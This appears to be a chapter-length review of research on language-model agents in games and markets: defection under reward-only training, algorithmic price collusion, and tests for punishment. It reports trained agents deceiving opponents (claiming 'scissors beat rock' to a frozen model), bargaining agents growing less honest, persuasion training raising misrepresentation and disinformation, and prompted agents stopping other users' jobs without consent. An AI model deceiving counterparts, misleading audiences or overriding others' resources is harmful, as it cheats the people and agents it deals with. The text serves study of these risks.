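The prisoner's dilemma payoffs are simple enough to show how a cooperative model becomes a greedy one. Suppose the rival cooperates with probability $y$, and for now ignores what happened in earlier rounds. The learner's expected payoffs are

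$$\text{cooperate: } 3y, \qquad \text{defect: } 5y + (1-y) = 1 + 4y.$$

If the rival cooperates with probability $y$, defecting earns $1 + y$ more than cooperating, so the incentive to defect is greatest when the rival is most cooperative. Suppose both agents start out cooperating 90% of the time. Cooperating then earns the learner 2.7 on average and defecting earns 4.6, while the average over all its sampled rounds is 2.89. The advantage is therefore −0.19 for cooperating and +1.71 for defecting. Nine samples in ten are cooperative, and each moves the weights slightly toward defection. The tenth is a defection and moves them further in the same direction.

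Let a single adjustable score $\theta$ set the learner's own probability of cooperating, $x = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected update is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = -\,x(1-x)(1+y).$$

With $x = y$, as in self-play, this is −0.02 when both agents cooperate 99% of the time, −0.17 at 90% and −0.375 at 50%, so the drift starts slowly and then speeds up. It would be zero for a model that never defected, as with the stuck pair, but Piche and colleagues include a small bonus for randomness in this game that keeps some defections in the sample.

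Each defection also lowers the rival's score by $4 - y$ points. At 90% cooperation, the learner gains 1.9 points by defecting and the rival loses 3.1. As in the two-firm market, the learner's update leaves out the rival's loss. In self-play each agent averages $1 + 3x - x^2$ points, which falls from 2.89 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0.9 to zero. Each update improves the agent's results against the opponent it has just faced, but also makes its next opponent less cooperative.

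Retaliation could reverse this. Suppose the rival is less likely by $\Delta$ to cooperate in the round after a defection, and the learner's own later choices stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value used in the experiment, defecting stops paying when

$$0.9\,\Delta\,(4 - x) > 1 + y.$$

If a rival cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation, $\Delta$ has to exceed 0.68, so its cooperation rate would have to fall below about 22% after a single defection. The drop is much smaller for a polite model that usually forgives.

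Training on these payoffs doesn't teach the agents to retaliate either. As long as defection earns more, the updates make it more likely after every history. The effect is strongest after the rival has cooperated, because a mostly cooperative pair sees that history most often, so the gap $\Delta$ shrinks. Once both agents always defect, an agent that tries cooperating earns 0 instead of 1, and its update makes it less likely to try again. The pair could escape only if both agents changed together.

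If the game continues indefinitely, a grim trigger sustains cooperation as an equilibrium at these payoffs for any discount factor of at least 0.5. The agents' discount factor was well above that, but they still didn't find a cooperative equilibrium. The same drift toward defection would benefit a cartel's customers, but whether it occurs among pricing agents is a separate empirical question.

### How cooperative models are before training

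Language models start with different dispositions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma and seldom retaliated against an opponent that defected only occasionally. GPT-4 played grim trigger, defecting permanently after its opponent defected once. These models are old, but by the calculation above, defection is profitable against the forgiving ones.

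Newer models differ just as much when helping lowers their own reward. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave untrained models a choice between a local reward of 0.35 and paying a fee $k$ to uncover a hazard in another agent's task. Uncovering it earned the pair 1 point, of which the helper received a share $\alpha$. The helper therefore gains only if $\alpha$ exceeds $0.35 + k$, although the pair gains even when $\alpha$ is well below that. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when $\alpha$ was just below this threshold and always helped when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the cases where helping lowered its own reward, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, even though both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their written reasons, they acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

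So GPT-5.6 Sol already behaves as a reward-only agent would in this game, without further training. The other two models start out more generous than such an agent, and Malenfant does not report how reward-only training affects their generosity. The models in Piche and colleagues' experiments were far smaller.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) got the same result as Piche and colleagues with a different algorithm and a smaller model. They trained pairs of two-billion-parameter Gemma models with PPO, showing each agent only the rules and the last round's moves. In all five runs of the prisoner's dilemma, the pair ended in mutual defection.

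The experiments also included the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by going after a stag together but either can catch a hare alone. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who hunts the stag. Nine of ten runs still ended with both agents hunting hare. The average reward was 1.30, against 3.96 when both hunted stag. If its partner is unreliable, an agent earns more on average by hunting hare, so training on average reward can lead both agents to hunt hare before either becomes a reliable partner. Training on reward alone can therefore leave agents badly off even in a game where cooperation needs no threat to sustain it.

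### Exploiting an opponent that listens

The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split were honest, likely because lying no longer increased their reward. Once a rival claims ten coins regardless of the message it receives, no message changes the outcome, so training does not reinforce lying.

The result was different against a rival that responds to messages. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on its own reward in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight OpenAI model whose weights they kept frozen. Averaged over three runs, the small model did poorly for about 50 training steps, then its reward climbed while the large model's fell. Part of its strategy was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors and its partner had rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that its partner should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B went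 along with this. In the published transcript, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other agent was deceiving it.

They repeated the experiment against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, and saw a similar rise after roughly 150 steps, with the trained agent again making false claims about which hand wins. They did only one run because of the cost of access. Both victim models ran at low reasoning effort, and neither could learn from being cheated. The experiments show that an agent trained on reward alone can find a weakness in a fixed opponent, but not that a current frontier model reasoning at full length would accept that scissors beat rock.

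Deception also increased in a bargaining game. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had a buyer and a seller exchange messages and simultaneous price offers over cheap groceries. A deal was always possible, and both sides earned nothing if they failed to reach one. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a close variant, using its own share of the gains as the reward. Training only the buyer moved the price in the buyer's favour by 45% of the available gain. Training only the seller moved it in the seller's favour by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm, and with the 47% shift the average buyer paid more than the goods were worth to it. On a judge model's honesty scale from 0 to 4, the trained buyer's rating fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by up to 0.72.

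When one model learned both roles in self-play, it closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available. Prices rose in the seller's favour, but the lost sales offset part of that advantage. The examples printed by Miceli-Barone and colleagues show bland messages before and after training, but much harsher offers afterwards, so some of the measured drop in honesty may reflect bolder prices instead of new lies. They trained a single base model without step-by-step reasoning, and it had no memory of earlier deals, so it could not punish a hard bargainer in later ones.

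Hard bargaining does not necessarily prevent deals when the other side's policy is fixed. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer trained against a regulated seller learned to open with aggressive offers and then adjust its language, which kept the rate of completed deals high.

The most complete exploitation came from an agent that could observe its opponent learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues let one agent in the prisoner's dilemma update its weights only after the other had updated several times, and rewarded it for its total over the whole period. It averaged 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10, far below the 1 point each player gets from mutual defection. The agent cooperated just enough to keep the other cooperating, then gradually stopped. It too was trained only on its own payoff, and being rewarded over a longer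 period made it better at exploiting its opponent but was not enough to make it keep cooperating.

### Competing for an audience

The harm in all these games falls on players, but in *Moloch's Bargain*, the source of the earlier example of exaggerating sellers, it falls on customers, voters and readers. El and Zou trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with two methods. For each of 1,024 electronics products, political candidates or news stories, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred and the reasoning behind it. The other method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. Neither method checked whether a winning message was true.

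GPT-4o then checked for harmful content. In this table, the gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Method | Gain | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection | 6.3 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection | 0.1 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% |
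| Elections, Qwen | Rejection | 2.4 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from the first row with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from the second. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by less than 6% of its starting level. The election summary likewise takes the vote gain from Llama and the harms from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from a single run, in which disinformation nearly tripled.

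Two results don't fit a simple trade of honesty for success. Qwen gained almost no sales under rejection fine-tuning but still misrepresented products more often, so higher sales can't explain the increase. After training, Llama's social media posts won more readers and contained less disinformation. Most of the other measures rose with training, and the persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou establish a tendency that depends on the model and the task.

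### Larger groups

The evidence on bigger groups comes from agents that were only prompted. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each user has a separate agent to a single coordinator that serves every user, using five recent models and 77 scenarios in which the users' requests compete for something scarce. No agent was trained on its user's payoff, so such training can't explain the results.

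The teams did worse than the coordinators in all four settings. In one, 4 to 16 researcher agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 64% and 32%. Much of the loss came from inaction. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In another setting, agents placed group food orders and bookings, and the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed it before the message arrived.

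These failures look different from trained defection, and plain instructions can correct some of them. In a clinic where urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without a message channel than with one, so communication alone did not prevent the failures.

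Some agents did advance their users' interests at others' expense. In the shared computing budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two episodes, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes where this happened usually ended with a higher total value than other episodes of the same scenario.

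## Measuring how far a market outcome lies from competition

Researchers measure how far a group of sellers is from competing by building artificial markets simple enough that they can calculate both the prices competing sellers would charge and the prices a single owner of all the firms would charge. They then see where the agents' prices lie between the two.

### Two markets with calculable outcomes

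The economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used the most common of these markets in 2020 to study simpler learning algorithms. Two firms pay 1 to make each unit and choose prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the same time. Their products differ slightly, so a small price cut attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them. Firm $i$ serves the share

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}.$$

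The 2 stands for the quality of each product, and the 1 in the denominator for customers who buy nothing. If the 0.25 were smaller, customers would switch more readily.

A firm that raises its price slightly earns more from each customer but loses some of them. The two effects cancel when

$$p_i - 1 = \frac{0.25}{1-q_i}.$$

Both firms satisfy this condition at a price of 1.473, where each earns 22.29 per 100 potential customers. A single owner of both firms loses nothing when customers move from one to the other, so the combined share $q_1+q_2$ replaces $q_i$ in the condition. The price is then 1.925, and each firm earns 33.75. As in the Cournot market, a firm can earn more in the short run by cheating. If it cuts its price to 1.66 while its partner stays at 1.925, it earns about 41 and its partner earns about 20.

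Tran and Yu use this game alongside the trading market described earlier, which follows Albert Kyle's 1985 model. Informed traders learn how far an asset's value $v$ lies above or below its average, and each places an order $x_i$. Uninformed traders add random orders. The market maker sees only the total order $y$ and sets the price $p = \lambda y$, so an informed trader earns $(v-p)x_i$. Because orders move the price, a cartel of informed traders raises its profits by keeping its orders small.

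Tran and Yu measure how aggressively a trader acts by its intensity, $\beta_i = x_i/v$, and the market's depth by $s$, the typical size of the random orders relative to the typical size of $v$. In a deeper market, random orders hide the informed ones better, so each order moves the price less. With $s = 1$, each of two competing traders has an intensity of 0.71, and each of two cartel members has an intensity of 0.53. Both intensities grow in proportion to $s$.

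### The outcome index

The outcome index places an observed number between the two reference points:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{competitive}}{\text{monopoly} - \text{competitive}}.$$

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under a monopoly or cartel, and it can be calculated from prices, profits or total trading intensity. Total intensity is lower under a cartel than under competition, so subtracting the competitive value from the observed and cartel values gives two negative differences. The index is the ratio of these differences, so it still rises when agents trade less intensely.

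Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of language-model agents play the pricing game. The August 2026 revision includes 21 runs with GPT-5.2, in which the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19. The two indices are

$$\text{price: } \frac{1.79-1.473}{1.925-1.473} \approx 0.70, \qquad \text{profit: } \frac{27.19-22.29}{33.75-22.29} \approx 0.43.$$

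Fish and colleagues describe both averages as about halfway to monopoly. But if both firms had charged exactly 1.79 in every run, each would have earned 32.5, for a profit index of 0.89. Prices must therefore have differed widely between runs, between the two firms in a run, or both. Tran and Yu found such differences when they ran GPT-5.2 under the same protocol in eight shorter sessions. Two sessions reached cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price, one ended with unequal prices, two settled at low prices, and two ended with prices still falling. Across the eight sessions, the price index averaged 1.23 and the profit index averaged 0.27.

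The price index and the profit index differ even when both firms always charge the same price. A price halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels yields 71% of the extra profit that firms would earn by moving from competition to monopoly, because profit changes little near its peak. Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls.

### Instructions and price-war fears

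The main experiment by Fish and colleagues used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the sole seller. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit from the last 100 periods, plus notes it had written the period before. It did not know the demand formula and could not send messages. A prompt asked the agents to maximise long-run profit, but they were not trained on their profits.

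Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. The versions differed only at the end of the opening paragraph. The first told the agent to explore but to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Under the second prompt, the average price was 1.689, an index of 0.48. The first prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The agents did not need the hint about lower prices, since when Fish and colleagues asked agents under the first prompt whether undercutting sells more, all 20 answers were yes.

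A similar change of wording affected profits in auctions, where competition should leave two bidders with no profit. Each bidder kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt mentioned that low bids save money, and 0.6% when it mentioned that high bids win more often.

Efforts to avoid price wars may be part of the explanation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to early periods, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and recorded the next price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 0.09 on the index. The increase was 0.058 under the second prompt but 0.020 under the first, perhaps because agents given the first prompt were already cautious.

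The content of the inserted sentences affects prices, even if erasing the notes does too. When Fish and colleagues inserted sentences about undercutting and erased the notes in the same way, prices fell by 0.038. The effect is small compared with the distance between either prompt's prices and competitive prices, and it applies to a single decision, not to the market's eventual outcome.

### What the agents see

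In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) started from the first prompt and changed what the agent sees and how it answers. They ran each arrangement five times in the same pricing game, using Gemini 3 Flash.

| Arrangement | Price index |
|---|---|
| Standard: one price per period, full history, rival's price visible | 0.97 |
| Agent picks from a list of 21 prices | 1.09 |
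| Agent gives a probability for each of the 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| Summary of past results at each price, instead of the full history | 0.53 |
| Summary, with the rival's price hidden | 0.31 |
| Summary, rival's price hidden, probabilities, one decision per 50 periods | 0.14 |

The information given to the agents affected the index greatly, while the form of their answers made little difference. The summary was the only single change that lowered the index in every run. With the rival's price hidden, the index ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93 across runs. When the full history was cut to five periods and the agent chose from the list, the index was 1.13, so how the history was organised mattered more than its length. The share of agents' notes that discussed the rival's behaviour in some way fell from 98% with the full history and visible prices to 3% with summaries,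 hidden prices and probabilities.

For agents restricted to the list, Bichler and colleagues recalculated the reference prices as 1.49 and 1.91, and they attribute the scores slightly above 1 to this choice. The choice cannot be the whole explanation, because an index of 1.13 on this scale corresponds to a price of about 1.96, which is above the monopoly price on either scale.

Bichler and colleagues also used a market with identical goods, where the cheapest seller serves everyone and ties split the customers. Each unit costs 0.10, customers pay at most 0.36, and prices move in steps of 0.013. If both firms charge two steps above cost, a firm that undercuts by one step wins the whole market at half the margin, so its profit doesn't rise. Prices up to 0.126 are therefore competitive equilibria. The index is set to 0 at cost, so scores up to 0.10 still count as competition. Customers kept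 15% of the available surplus when both agents had the full history, and 95% when both worked from summaries of their own results and answered with probabilities.

Other patterns appeared when the two agents saw different information. In one run, an agent with the full history faced one that saw summaries and its rival's price. The first agent held its price at the ceiling of 0.36. The second matched that price two thirds of the time and charged one step less otherwise, which earned it 66% of the profit. When Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price from the second agent, the lowest price cycled around an average of 0.26, still far above the competitive level, and the second agent took 71% of the profit. These are single runs, but they show that an agent can follow a high price it never sees, just from the fact that its own higher prices still sell.

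### Markets with different models

Sellers may also buy their agents from different developers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the pricing game to four firms and used the cheapest model from each of four developers, set to the least reasoning it allows. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 periods for each of eleven combinations of models. The table lists seven of these combinations, with an index of customers' surplus that is 1 under competition and 0 under monopoly.

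| Firms run by | Profit index | Price index | Customers' surplus index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 1.33 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 1.78 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude, two each | 0.92 | 1.03 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, two each | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| All four, one each | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

Across all the mixed markets together, the profit index was not significantly lower than in markets with a single model, though the market with one firm per model was the clearest exception. The index depended more on which models took part. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and both Gemini and Claude nearly stopped changing their prices after about 30 periods, so markets with Gemini tended to stay at a high price. The agents that kept prices high did not earn the most. In markets with two Gemini and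 two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek firms a profit index of 0.87 and the Gemini firms 0.59.

The GPT markets had an average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price, but would look like the most competitive in the table if judged only by profits. The profit index cannot distinguish prices far above the monopoly price from prices below the competitive price when both give the same profit. For example, each of the four firms earns 0.034 per potential customer if they all charge 3.00, because most customers buy nothing, and earns the same if they all charge 1.14. The profit index is about −0.40 at both prices, while the price index is 2.31 at 3.00 and −0.27 at 1.14. Lee therefore reports both indices, along with a count of runs that ended far above the monopoly price, which 14 of the 20 GPT markets did.

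Measures of concentration can also mislead. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents, acting as firms, choose quantities of two goods. Each firm could make one good at a cost of 40 and the other at 50. The researchers measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a single seller, and compared customers' surplus with its competitive level. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm stopped making its more expensive good, leaving one seller of each. Concentration reached 1 for both goods, and surplus fell to 0.73 of the competitive level.

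The concentration figure alone would not have shown harm. The price of each good was 100 minus half the quantity sold. If the cheaper producer of each good had sold 100 units at a price of 50, its rival could not have entered profitably. Concentration would still have been 1, but customers would have had 1.86 times the competitive surplus. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the markets, but only a few of them reduced customers' surplus.

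### Fixed rules that look like strategies

A correct price or profit index still does not show why the market ended up where it did. Suppose two traders in Kyle's market always order exactly the asset's value, so each has an intensity of 1 at any depth. Their total intensity stays at 2, while the competitive total is $1.41s$ and the cartel total $1.06s$. For $I$ traders who each order $b$ times the value, Tran and Yu derive the index

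$$\Delta(s) = \frac{2I}{I-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{I}\,b}{s}\right).$$

With $I = 2$ and $b = 1$, this gives

$$\Delta(1) = 4(1 - 1.414) \approx -1.66, \qquad \Delta(2) = 4(1 - 0.707) \approx 1.17.$$

The traders appear to compete more fiercely than the equilibrium predicts in the thin market but appear more restrained than a cartel in the deep one, although they follow the same rule in both markets. Their profit index at $s = 2$ is 0.97, so they earn almost as much as a cartel and the market maker loses that money, even though neither trader is holding back because of the other.

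Prompted models trade in a similar way. When market depth rises by 1%, the best order size also rises by 1%, but models without reasoning raised theirs by only 0.03% to 0.34%. Pairs of Qwen3-8B traders scored −5.10 on the intensity index in a thin market and 1.37 in a deep one. The deep-market score indicates a cartel, but the traders earned less than competitive traders would have.

In the pricing game, the index for a fixed pricing rule can depend on the unit of currency. Suppose a new unit is worth a tenth of the old one, so cost becomes 10, the competitive price 14.73 and the monopoly price 19.25. Nothing real has changed, and every equilibrium keeps its index. But the index changes for a seller that always adds 0.50 to its cost, as one of Tran and Yu's trained agents learned to do. With a cost of 1, it charges 1.50 and has an index of 0.06, which is almost exactly competitive. With a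 cost of 10, it charges 10.50 and has an index of −0.94.

When Tran and Yu tested prompted agents under their own prompt, a tenfold change in the currency unit moved the index in six of seven cases. They call this anchoring on the currency. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 1.86, which corresponds to prices far above the monopoly level, to 0.98, which would look like successful collusion.

### Changing the units, the rivals and the goal

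These examples suggest checking whether the index moves when the market's depth or currency changes. If it does, the agents are not playing an equilibrium, collusive or competitive. GPT-5.5 with reasoning passed this check in the trading market, scoring 0.04 in the thin version and 0.01 in the deep one. Fish and colleagues used three currency units, so their result does not depend on a single unit, but their averages pool the three. Lee used only one unit, and every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, regardless of who the other sellers were. Repeating the experiment with a cost of 10 would show whether the agents set their opening prices in proportion to cost or favor those particular numbers.

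Another check is to run the agent without rivals. In Kyle's market with $s = 1$, a lone trader should have an intensity of 1, and each of two competing traders should have 0.71. If an agent places the same orders with and without a rival, its restraint cannot be a response to the rival. The same check matters in the pricing game, where a sole seller does best at a price of about 1.80. If two firms each ignored the other and charged that price, they would score 0.73 without coordinating.

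The third check changes the agent's goal to maximizing only the current period's profit. Such an agent has no reason to hold back now for higher prices later, so if it scores as high as an agent that values future profits, patience does not explain the score. In the trading market, Tran and Yu's simplest learners, which keep a table of estimated rewards for each action, closed 0.86 of the gap to the cartel when they valued future profits, while versions that ignored the future scored 1.24.

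A short-sighted agent can also be used to test other evidence of collusion. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, with a coefficient of 0.10 under the first prompt and 0.02 under the second, and they read this as consistent with rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu obtained a larger coefficient, 0.21, from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, when they instructed it to consider only the current period. Such an agent has no reason to punish its rival, so prices that move together are weak evidence of punishment.

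Fish and colleagues tried a milder change of goal by telling agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Among fully rational sellers, this should weaken collusion. The average price was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often with it. The agents' high prices may never have depended on patience, or the agents may not have acted on the instruction. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future may have made the agents think about it more.

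Passing one of these checks does not establish collusion either. GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning scored 1.21 in the thin trading market and 1.39 in the deep one, which is cartel-like and fairly steady. But when Tran and Yu forced one trader to deviate, the other showed no measurable response.

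## Testing whether high prices are enforced by punishment

Whether a cartel is enforced depends on how a rival would respond to a price cut. Past prices contain few examples of this response because members of a working cartel rarely cut prices. With software agents, researchers can copy the market, make one agent cut its price in the copy, and see how the other responds. Calvano and colleagues did this in 2020 with simple pricing algorithms. Tran and Yu adapted the method to language models, whose answers can vary from one call to the next.

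### Forcing one price cut

In the two-firm pricing game, the test has seven steps:

1. Let the agents play for a while, then save the state of the market.
2. Copy the market, including both agents' histories, their notes to themselves and all the random draws still to come. Every call to a model carries a seed that depends only on the session, the agent and the period, so the copies should give the same answers until the agents see something different.
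3. In one copy, replace one agent's price for a single period. The new price is either 10% lower or the one that earns the agent most in that period.
4. Let both copies continue for another four to eight periods.
5. Divide the fall in the rival's price one period after the cut by the size of the cut.
6. Compare this response with that of a rival that maximises only its current profit.
7. Compare the deviating agent's profits in the two copies to see whether the cut paid.

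Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the test forces one of them down to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63, but still charges 1.81 in a copy of the run without the forced cut, its response is 0.18/0.18 = 1, meaning it matched the full cut.

Part of that response can be explained without punishment, because a firm that cares only about the current period also charges less when its rival does. In this market, such a firm's most profitable price is 1.618 when its rival charges 1.81 and 1.541 when its rival charges 1.63. It would therefore cut its price by 0.077 in response to a cut of 0.18, or about 0.43 per unit of the rival's cut. Only a response above 0.43 suggests punishment.

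In the same example, each firm earns 32.8 per 100 potential customers when both charge 1.81. A firm that cuts its price earns 36.7 in that period. If it then returns to 1.81 while the rival matches the cut for one period, it earns 23.0. Tran and Yu discount profits by 5% per period, so the firm gains 3.9 and then loses 9.3, a net loss of about 24% of one period's competitive profit. If the rival had not responded, the firm would have gained 18% of that profit. If the rival had matched 43% of the cut, the firm would have broken even.

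These differences are small, so profit alone is weak evidence of punishment. In a market where two GPT-5.2 agents had settled at about this price, forced price cuts lost 0.28 in profit on average. When Tran and Yu told the agents to consider only current profit, the rival behaved like a best responder, but the cuts still lost 0.29 because the agent that had cut its price also changed its own later prices. Tran and Yu therefore rely on the size of the rival's response for GPT-5.2.

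In the trading market, the benchmark for a rival's response to a deviation is no change in its trading. A trader that maximises current profit trades less when its rival trades more, just as a Cournot firm produces less when its rival produces more. If the rival trades more aggressively after a deviation, maximising current profit cannot explain its response.

### Testing the test

The method works only if the two copies would have behaved alike without the forced deviation. To check this, Tran and Yu ran pairs of copies with no deviation forced. Copies of a model run on their own server placed the same order in 94% to 98% of calls. For a model accessed through OpenAI's API, where fixing the random seed makes outputs only approximately repeatable, the figure was 23% to 45%. The average difference between copies was close to zero in both cases, so disagreement makes the estimates less precise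 but does not bias them.

The test also has to detect punishment where it exists. Tran and Yu told two Qwen3-8B pricing agents to hold the monopoly price of 1.925 and to answer any substantial cut with a period at the competitive price of 1.473. The most profitable one-period cut is to about 1.66. A rival that follows the instruction drops its price by 0.452 after a cut of about 0.263, so its response is 1.72 times the cut. The test measured a response of 1.72, and the cut lost money. The response was 1.30 for Q-learning algorithms, simple table-based learners that Calvano and colleagues had found to punish price cuts in this game.

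In the trading market, the instruction was to order 0.35 times the asset's value, or the full value if the other trader had recently ordered much more than its share. Qwen3-8B traders responded to a deviation by raising their intensity by 0.34, and GPT-5.4-nano traders by 0.58.

A variant of this instruction shows how noise can prevent enforcement. The traders could no longer see each other's orders, only the total order flow, which includes the random orders of uninformed traders. They were told to punish whenever the total exceeded a limit. Random orders often pushed it over that limit, so the traders punished each other when nobody had cheated, and their combined intensity was 0.97 instead of the agreed 0.70. When one of them did cheat, the other's response was only 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and cheating was profitable. Tran and Yu label this case "false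 alarms" because the traders punished noise, not because the test wrongly detected punishment.

In 140 tests on language-model traders with no instruction to punish, only two responses were significantly above zero, about as many as chance would produce. But in 116 of those tests the traders saw only the total order flow, and in the control even agents told to punish barely responded in that setting. The other 24 tests, where traders could see each other's orders, are stronger evidence. None found a significant response, and after a best-response deviation the typical test could detect a response of 0.06, far below the 0.34 of the traders told to punish.

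### Subtracting the ordinary response

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, measure the response over a longer period and then subtract what a best responder would have done. Their agents set prices with a Q-learning table, to which they attached a small language model that had almost no influence on the price. After letting a pair settle, they forced one agent to charge four steps less than its rival, on a grid where each step is about 0.023. They then added up how far the rival's price fell below its price in the untouched copy over the next 25 rounds:

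$$E = \sum_{h=1}^{25}\left(p_h^{\text{no cut}} - p_h^{\text{cut}}\right), \qquad E_{\text{net}} = E - E_{\text{myopic}}.$$

Here $p_h$ is the rival's price $h$ rounds after the cut. $E_{\text{myopic}}$ is the same sum for an imaginary rival that, in every round, charges its most profitable price given what the deviating agent charged against the real rival.

For pairs that stayed together, saw each other's prices and could not send messages, $E$ was 6.99 steps and $E_{\text{net}}$ was 3.61, so ordinary best responses accounted for 48% of what looked like punishment. The share was 51% and 71% in two other arrangements. In a fourth, the imaginary rival cut its price by more than the agents did, so $E_{\text{net}}$ was negative.

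Some of these shares are too high because the rival could not always detect the cut. The rival's table recorded the other agent's last price only as one of four ranges, and 43% of the forced cuts left the price in the same range. The rival never responded to those cuts, but the formula still subtracts the cut a best responder would have made. When the price moved to a different range, best responses accounted for 32% to 50% of the apparent punishment in the three arrangements with a positive net score.

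Adding up many rounds also avoids mistaking a slow best responder for a punisher. Arslan and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, a rival that follows its best response gradually or after a delay has a net score of zero. If the rival's price ends up moving $G$ times as far as the best response, its net score is $(G-1)E_{\text{myopic}}$. However, real punishment can lower the score. If a rival's low price keeps the deviating agent's price low, the hypothetical best responder also charges less, so the formula subtracts more.

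### What a response proves

A rival that responds to a price cut much more strongly than a best responder would may still not be punishing it. According to Arslan and colleagues, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes high prices sustained by reward and punishment from those that are not. Forcing a price cut may not be enough to tell the two apart. Tran and Yu report that Epivent and Lambin showed in 2024 that Q-learning algorithms also start price wars after a rival raises its price. Retaliation would not explain those price wars, because a firm gains customers when its rival raises its price.

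Tran and Yu found the same pattern. When one Q-learner cut its price, the other cut its own price by 1.27 times as much. When one raised its price by 10%, the other cut its price by 1.26 times the amount of the rise. Learners that valued only current profit did not respond significantly to either change.

The test can show that a particular price cut is unprofitable, but not that the rival's response is a threat aimed at undercutting. The Q-learners' response did make price cuts unprofitable. But the algorithms may have learned a single path of prices and react badly to anything else, which would make the price war an accident of training instead of a penalty for cheating. Responding to any departure doesn't rule out a punishment strategy, though, because the grim trigger in the two-firm example also responds to every change, including one that helps the other firm.

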